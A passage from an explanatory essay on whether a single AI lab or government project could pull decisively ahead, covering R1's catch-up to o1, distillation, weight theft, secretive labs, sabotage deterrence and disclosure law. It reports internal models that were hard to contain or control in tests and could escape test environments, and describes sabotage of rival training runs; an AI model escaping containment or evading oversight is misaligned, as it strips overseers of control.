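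Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June and called it a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent, also the lowest on record. These figures come from different tests and don't form a trend. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that technological leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. He relies on an earlier fall in the gap, from nine percent to two in thirteen months.

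A small gap in test scores can still mean a long delay. If one model gets 98 percent of the questions right and another gets 96, the second makes twice as many mistakes. Its developer might need a few weeks or a year to catch up. Abiri may be right that leads are short, but lags measured in months are better evidence of that than score gaps.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. The American lead over China is within the range that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive if progress became very fast. But to dominate the world, a project would have to be ahead of all its rivals, including those in its own country, and no American company has such a lead over the others, at least in released models.

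### From o1 to R1

The best-known case of a rival catching up began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Before answering, this model wrote out a long chain of reasoning in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI reported that the full version of o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o.

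OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. It published graphs showing that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to work on a problem. It included several complete examples of the model's reasoning, but did not disclose its training data, its algorithm or how it decided which reasoning to reward. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. Rivals could still tell from what OpenAI published that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

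In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already published a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power, which it would later use for R1, and had applied it to mathematics. It still had to find out what to reward. Some researchers guessed that o1 searched through many possible steps, as a chess program does, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and couldn't make either work well at scale.

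DeepSeek's successful method was simpler. The company gave its V3 model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning separately from the answer, but gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's AIME score rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent, and it began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

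DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning and added further rounds of training for other tasks. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, about the same as the latest version of o1. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with its weights, a paper on the method (including the failed attempts) and six smaller models trained on R1's answers. DeepSeek did not release the training data or code.

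R1 also seems to have needed much less compute than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and that o1 took perhaps 4 × 10^25, although the o1 figure is a guess based on GPT-4o.

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish the evidence. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that it hadn't copied reasoning from OpenAI's models. But it said that the web pages it used to train V3 contained many answers written by those models.

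Even if OpenAI is right, copying can't easily explain the main discovery, which is that a model can learn to reason better by practising on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek couldn't have copied o1's full reasoning on any significant scale, because OpenAI hid it. Answers from OpenAI's other models may well have made V3 a better starting point, but R1-Zero improved through this practice. Others could also test the method because DeepSeek had published it, and within days researchers at Berkeley used it to teach a small model to solve a number puzzle for about $30.

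### Finding the same thing separately

Epoch AI suggests that rivals try much harder once an AI breakthrough shows them that something is possible, as runners did after the first four-minute mile. Runners had spent years trying to break four minutes before Roger Bannister did it in 1954, and another man managed it within seven weeks. In AI, Moonshot announced its own reasoning model on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information to go on.

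In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made the same discovery before either had published anything about it. Both were working on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true at once when each involves three yes-or-no variables. With n variables there are 2^n combinations of values. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying every combination, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the time needed by any method would still grow exponentially, for example as 1.1^n.

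OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic then posted its own. Anthropic's account, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, dates the core algorithm to 16 October, when an internal Claude model found it with no human input. OpenAI's release came ten days later, so it can't have given Anthropic the idea. The release doesn't show when OpenAI's AI found the answer, so either company may have been first.

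This example probably makes independent discovery look more likely than usual, because both companies already knew that the hypothesis was worth attacking. A hidden improvement to language models is not a famous problem that rivals already know to work on. Still, several physicists thought of the chain reaction almost at once after the discovery of fission, and today's AI companies may also reach the same ideas independently because they have similar models, papers and former colleagues.

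Simple probability shows why the number of rivals matters. Suppose each of k rivals would take T years on average to find an idea, and is equally likely to find it at any moment. The average time before one of them does is T/k, and the chance that the leader still has the idea to itself after t years is

e^(−kt/T).

If each rival takes an average of two years to find the leader's idea, a leader with one rival has a 61 percent chance of still being the only lab with the idea after a year. With four rivals, the chance falls to 14 percent, and the average lead is six months. These figures assume that the rivals search independently. If they all share the same blind spot, as LeCun fears, the lead could last much longer.

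### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. The developer sends the stronger model thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1, turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and using these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

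A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and use it many times. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

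On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

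None of these people is neutral, but Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. If the factor is three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to about 3.3, which closes 48 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. If the factor is five, distillation closes 70 percent. The American official and the Chinese developers could therefore be describing the same facts.

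Distillation has limits too. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on the AIME maths exam, close to R1's 79.8, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9. Some abilities also require training by trial and error, so the follower still has to set up its own reinforcement learning. And a developer can't start collecting answers until it can use the stronger model, so if it relies on distillation alone, it will stay a few months behind.

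Chinese developers also seem to be very good at their work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers this as the simplest explanation for how a model as small as GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, could match the best public American models. Z.ai has been building the GLM series since 2021.

A crackdown on distillation might help settle the argument. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. But the United States was also restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell how much each policy contributed.

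### Stolen secrets and stolen models

Theft can give a rival what a company refuses to publish or sell. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. Such documents could save a rival a lot of work, but the rival would still have to build the equipment, as the Soviet Union did after it obtained plans of the atomic bomb.

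Outsiders have also broken into AI companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and read employees' discussions of their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI kept its models. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that a security start-up had got into some of its business systems, though not its model weights.

Stolen weights would help a rival much more than messages would. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model, and Mistral confirmed the leak. A rival that stole a leader's newest model would catch up that day, but would start to fall behind again unless it could improve the model as fast as the leader. If it had enough chips, it could also use the model for its own AI research, so the theft would help it more as models get better at research.

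The known cases can't show how common theft is. Prosecutors and companies learn mostly about thieves who make mistakes, and a government that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret.

### A leader that releases nothing

A company that keeps its best model to itself avoids some of these losses. Outsiders cannot distil the model because they cannot query it. Rivals also do not find out that the advance is possible, which was one of the most useful things they learned from o1-preview.

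Suppose again that the leader has four rivals, who would each take two years on average to find its idea. The leader's average lead would be six months if it kept its success secret, but only two if news of the success made rivals search three times as effectively. These figures are invented, but they show why the lag between released products may underestimate the lead of a lab that hides its work. R1 came out 130 days after rivals first saw o1-preview, but some OpenAI staff had known about the method for much longer.

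The hidden leader would also keep learning from everyone else's papers and products. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to benefit increasingly from using their best models for their own research, and thinks this could widen the gap even if rivals' share of the world's compute stays the same. A lead of a few months could then grow while the company was selling nothing.

A lone lab would still have to worry about independent discovery, departing staff and spies. Barnett and Scher discuss a future in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. For this to work, security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from getting the models but weak enough for rival governments to see how far each project had got. To hide its lead, a lone lab would need to keep out those governments as well.

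A company can't be sure of its own lead, because it can compare its unreleased model only with what its rivals have released. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had an unpublished refutation of the same hypothesis. A company in that position could easily believe it was months ahead when a competitor was level with it.

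## Secretive start-ups, government projects and models companies keep to themselves

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is probably the closest thing in AI today to a lone lab. It sells nothing and has published nothing about its research. Outsiders know a fair amount about what Anthropic and OpenAI are building, because both companies sell their models and publish long documents about them.

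### Two years of silence

Sutskever and his co-founders, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, promised one product, a safe superintelligence, and no releases before it. The forecasting company FutureSearch says in *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) that SSI has roughly 50 employees and has raised about $8 billion, or around $160 million per employee. Most of the money came from Nvidia in July 2026. The press usually puts that investment at $5 billion, but NVIDIA (2026) announced only that it was "substantial".

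By 25 November 2026 SSI had released no model, product or paper. The investor Gavin Baker had said a model would appear in August, but none did. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that SSI had built a model that changes its own parameters as it reads, so that what it learns lasts beyond the conversation. Nobody outside the company could check this. FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would announce anything in 2026 from 38 percent to 3 percent. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

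Sutskever has said that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. This sounds a little like the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects somebody to find, though there is no way to tell how similar they are. SSI also resembles the team Yudkowsky wanted in 2011, a few very bright people with nobody asking them for progress reports.

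SSI is much less isolated than its silence suggests. It relied mainly on Google's chips until its deal with Nvidia, which the companies say will give it about ten times as much compute. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among SSI's investors, so a direct competitor has been both a supplier and a part-owner. Nvidia invested after getting what it called "rare access" to SSI's research. The two companies will also work together on Nvidia's future chips, which SSI's rivals will presumably buy too.

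SSI also lost one of its founders, Gross, who left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory after Meta reportedly tried and failed to buy the company in 2025. In a message to staff and investors, posted in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever wrote that "we have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later he explained the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". He may have meant in 2025 only that the company had enough compute for its early experiments, but even a lab built around a new idea ended up needing a large supplier to find out whether the idea works.

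In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that SSI was not as far behind in compute as it looked, because bigger companies use so much of theirs to serve customers. He also softened his position on releases, saying that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

SSI has kept its results secret for more than two years, in an industry where people often change jobs. This is evidence against the critics of the lone-lab picture, but only weak evidence, because nobody knows whether SSI has a secret worth stealing. SSI has not hidden its inputs, and its staff and ideas came out of the open field. Sutskever had worked on several of the best-known advances in AI before he stopped publishing.

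Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab began almost as quietly but has behaved more like an ordinary company. It released its first model for broad use in July 2026, according to *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026). NVIDIA, which has invested in the start-up, says the lab also plans to use at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA chips, about as much power as the computing equipment at Colossus 2 draws. A small staff can keep quiet about its research, but at least one very large company will know if it buys that many chips.

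### Sutskever's bunker

In 2023, while he was still at OpenAI, Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He added that going into it would be optional. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report this in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, drawing on *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao.

He proposed the bunker for use after AGI had been built, because he thought governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that the scientists who had made it would need protection. His plan assumed that OpenAI would release AGI and that everybody would know who had built it, which is nearly the opposite of the lone-lab picture.

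### A Manhattan Project for AI

The second candidate is a government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think officials would let a start-up develop superintelligence by itself. In his forecast, the leading companies more or less voluntarily join a national effort, a few hundred of the best researchers move to a secure location, and the government helps build an enormous cluster of chips.

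In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. To do this, it asked Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give those companies' orders priority over other customers'. These measures would bring the companies more money and speed up their work, but would not make them secret.

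President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The programme is public and connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research on subjects such as fusion and new materials. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Los Alamos itself now runs a model that OpenAI installed on one of its supercomputers in 2025. The government had what its scientists needed in the 1940s, but it now relies on companies for the most important part, the AI models.

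By December 2026 the US government had not announced a project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast, although his forecast allows two more years. But it had influenced who could use some companies' models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Officials worried about hacking had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported complaints from investors and executives, who wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. The government therefore already sees some models before the public does, without running a laboratory.

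A government that wanted a single project could probably create one without nationalising any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. If the project took all the best chips, nobody else could do a frontier training run. Lawyers disagree about whether the act extends that far.

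Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it would be a good idea. Under her design, staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they increased a model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. She borrows from an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A board of technical experts could block the project from training its next model.

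Congress would have to give that board its powers, so the government could not hide the project from Congress as it hid the Manhattan Project. A government that wanted complete secrecy would have to give up some of these safeguards, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks a state project would be safer than competing companies.

Stopping everyone else from publishing would be harder still. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider whether the United States could classify AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. The government can require its own employees to keep secrets, but the First Amendment protects academic research, and probably commercial research to some extent. An order not to publish would be a prior restraint, which courts assume is unconstitutional unless publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think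 the government might have to convince a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, meets that test.

Even nuclear secrecy was imperfect. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped its case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An American state project would therefore have to stay ahead of university researchers who were free to publish, and a Chinese one wouldn't control researchers in America.

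### Would rivals sabotage it?

A project that everybody can see might still win if nobody stops it, but Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that somebody would. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

If the United States were close to superintelligence and China were not, China would have a reason to sabotage the American project whether or not it expected the Americans to keep control of their AI. If they lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else, and if they kept it, China would be at their mercy. The United States would have the same reason if the positions were reversed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists,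 whether or not anybody has declared it.

A rival would begin by spying to find out what to attack. Then it could blackmail an employee into tampering with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. If this failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself.

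A real bunker would be a bad place for a frontier AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, adding chips later would be harder, and an enemy would have years to sabotage the construction.

They are less fair to the Commission, describing its proposal as a desert compound full of top researchers, which satellites could easily spot. The Commission hadn't asked for a compound, but the large data centres that companies already own are just as visible, so the objection would also apply to a project spread across them.

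Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, replied in 2025 that deterrence of this kind has an observability problem. To sabotage a project in time, a rival has to know how close the project is to superintelligence. Satellites can show that a data centre is growing, but not that somebody inside has found a much better algorithm. Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's training runs strengthen this reply, since a decisive run might use only a small part of an ordinary-looking site. A nervous rival could also mistakenly attack a project that was nowhere near succeeding.

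Sabotage might not achieve much, either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran recovered within about a year. AI companies spread their work over many sites, and they can copy a trained model to another building much more easily than Iran could replace a centrifuge. But a year's delay would be very serious for a project whose only advantage was a six-month lead.

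Retaliation is another danger. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States and Israel did bomb Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. Hendrycks and colleagues are most believable when they say that missiles would probably be unnecessary, because spying and hacking are so much easier.

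The threat of sabotage seems most likely to deter a huge, openly declared project that takes several years. It is less likely to deter a company sprinting for a few months in an ordinary-looking data centre, because a rival might not notice the project in time to sabotage it.

### Kokotajlo's secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI before leading the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks such a sprint will happen by default. He set out his reasons in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. He expects the company that builds it to keep it secret for some months while using it to automate research and build something still more powerful.

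He starts from the premise that companies already wait before announcing new capabilities. He guessed that the delay was typically three to nine months from when a frontier capability first existed. OpenAI's first reasoning model roughly fits. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to the work behind o1-preview. OpenAI released that model almost ten months after the Reuters report. The secret also leaked in the way such secrets tend to, with outsiders learning the project's name and some of what it could do, but not how it worked.

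Kokotajlo expects the wait to get longer because the company's leaders will fear a public backlash and won't want competitors to race harder or the government to shut them down. He also thinks secrecy will get easier, because fewer people will need to know about the work once an AI can do research. Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored Chinese search engine, and Maven, its work on drone images for the Pentagon, both needed many employees and became public in 2018 when some of them objected. If only a few teams and the leadership know about an AGI, there will be fewer people to object.

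If people leave at the rate SignalFire found at Anthropic, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of 36 people who know about a secret model will leave within six months. With ten people, the chance is 43 percent. People who believe they are about to build AGI may be much less willing to leave, but a few dozen is still a lot of people to trust with such a big secret. Kokotajlo's argument therefore requires staff to be more loyal and fewer of them to know.

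He expects the company to keep its secret from the public, most politicians and most outside scientists, but not from the White House or the Chinese government. He thinks the company's leaders will bring in the White House early, partly because a president who is already involved will see a whistle-blower as a traitor. He thinks the Chinese government will find out anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

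This makes his prediction easier to believe but less useful to defenders of the lone-lab picture. Secrecy gives a project a lead only if it works against rivals, and Kokotajlo expects it to fail against the most important foreign rival. He worries mainly about safety, because a few dozen people would decide whether the AI was trustworthy, and they would have strong reasons to believe it was. He acknowledges that he would be wrong about secrecy if AGI needed training that is hard to hide, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

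### Models that companies don't release

Since Kokotajlo wrote, companies have held back several powerful models, but they have usually said so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but refused to release it to the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. OpenAI also delayed Astra over the summer. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it then decided to release the model broadly but limit access to its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

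Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", which the company described in a 186-page risk report in August 2026, is closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that staff were using it heavily for programming, long independent tasks and generating data. It was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal jobs, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought. Anthropic had no plans to release it, saying it trains many exploratory models that it never intends to sell. Without the report, people comparing released products would not have known to count this model.

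By late November 2026 the gap between companies' internal and public models seemed to have grown. Axios reported on the 24th that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

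Anthropic's reply is correct about safety, because a model that can escape its test environment is also dangerous inside a company, where it may have access to the company's own code. But a company that stops selling its best model and keeps using it for research would also learn things its rivals couldn't learn by buying access. Even if its employees were acting out of caution, competitors would be affected in much the same way as if the company were hoarding the model.

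### How far ahead a hidden project could get

In November 2026, METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, published the best outside evidence on research speed after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

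Readers can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic thought publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable commercial worry, and perhaps a reasonable safety worry too, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgement. A few days later Anthropic told investors that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

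A simple illustration shows why the speed matters. Suppose a company's research runs s times as fast as its rivals' for T months before they learn of it. In that time the company makes as much progress as its rivals would make in sT months, while they make only T months' worth. It has therefore added

(s − 1)T

months to its lead. The table uses the range of delays that Kokotajlo guessed:

| Research speed compared with rivals | Lead added in 3 months | In 6 months | In 9 months |
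|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 54 months | 81 months |

If AI doubles the speed of research, six months of secrecy would add six months of progress to a company's lead, which rivals could probably survive. At ten times the speed, it would add four and a half years. Hendrycks and colleagues use tenfold as a cautious example of what fully automated research might achieve. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers. They still consider a speed-up of only ten times, which suggests that much of the work could be held up by something other than thinking, such as waiting for experiments to run.

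It would be wrong to put METR's estimate straight into the table. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas s compares a company with its rivals. If the rivals' research has also sped up, by a factor of r, the lead added in months of their new progress is

(s/r − 1)T.

A company that doubles its speed gains nothing on a rival that does the same. If the rival reaches only 1.5 times its earlier speed, the company gains two months on it over six months. OpenAI also has strong unreleased models, so Anthropic's real advantage over it may be close to nothing. Anthropic's advantage over universities and small start-ups, which can use only the models that companies choose to sell, is probably growing.

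### What happens to the critics' arguments

Fast internal research does most damage to Hanson's argument that one project can't out-invent everyone else combined. He was thinking of a project whose share of the world's inventing depends on its share of the inventors. A lab that makes a share p of all advances would match everybody else together if its research ran

(1 − p)/p

times as fast as before while theirs stayed the same. A company that makes 25 percent of the advances would need to become three times as fast. A lab that makes 5 percent would need a factor of 19, and a basement team that makes 0.1 percent would need a factor of 999.

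So automated research could make it plausible for a single project to get far ahead of the others, but only if that project is already large. A small team in a basement would need the best model before it could benefit, and would have to get it from a company trying to use it for the same purpose. SSI might be an exception if it has a better method and the chips from Nvidia prove sufficient, but it hasn't demonstrated such a method to anyone outside a small circle.

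Arguments based on the recent record also get weaker. The leading companies release models within weeks or months of one another, but this is weak evidence about a model that a company never releases. Published papers will matter less if AI systems produce most of the new ideas inside companies that don't publish. People will still spread knowledge when they change jobs, though more slowly if fewer people understand the important parts.

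The arguments about physical inputs still hold almost entirely. Automated researchers need chips both to run on and for their experiments, so faster research probably increases a company's demand for data centres. Suppliers, lenders and foreign intelligence services will still notice those data centres. The argument from independent discovery also holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI both used internal AI to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

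### Rules on disclosure

California has the most direct law on unreleased models. Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using its models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

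The summaries are confidential, so they would help the state more than the public. A company has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to others, which may never happen with an internal model. The definitions are also narrow. A model counts as frontier only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and going by Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 didn't reach that. A developer counts as large only if it earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

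The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A company that expects a general-purpose model to reach it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Companies may also sign the EU's code of practice to show that they are following the law, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but they don't have to send regulators the full report on a model until they put it on the European market. It is debatable whether the law covers a model that a company uses only for its own research, particularly outside the EU.

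The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could see things that a satellite or a product test can't, but how much they learn about unreleased models will depend on standards that nobody has published yet. If auditors report only to the company, outsiders may not learn what they find.

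Kokotajlo wants much more openness. He suggests that once its AI reaches an agreed level, a company should publish its best internal scores and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study every model it is still using. The company should also publish its argument that the models are safe and let employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission. He used to oppose this openness because he thought it would make competitors race harder, but he now believes they will race as hard as they can anyway.

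He may be too confident about that. DeepSeek and others benefited from learning that OpenAI's reasoning models worked, and a public table of internal scores would give them a similar hint every few months. But the scores alone wouldn't reveal the method, and they would make it much harder for a company to get years ahead unnoticed.

SSI would escape most of the existing rules. It has no product, and so no sales to count toward California's $500 million threshold. It has put no model on the European market, and it isn't one of the six companies that Reuters named. Nvidia is one of the six and has seen some of SSI's research, but in its role as an investor in SSI.
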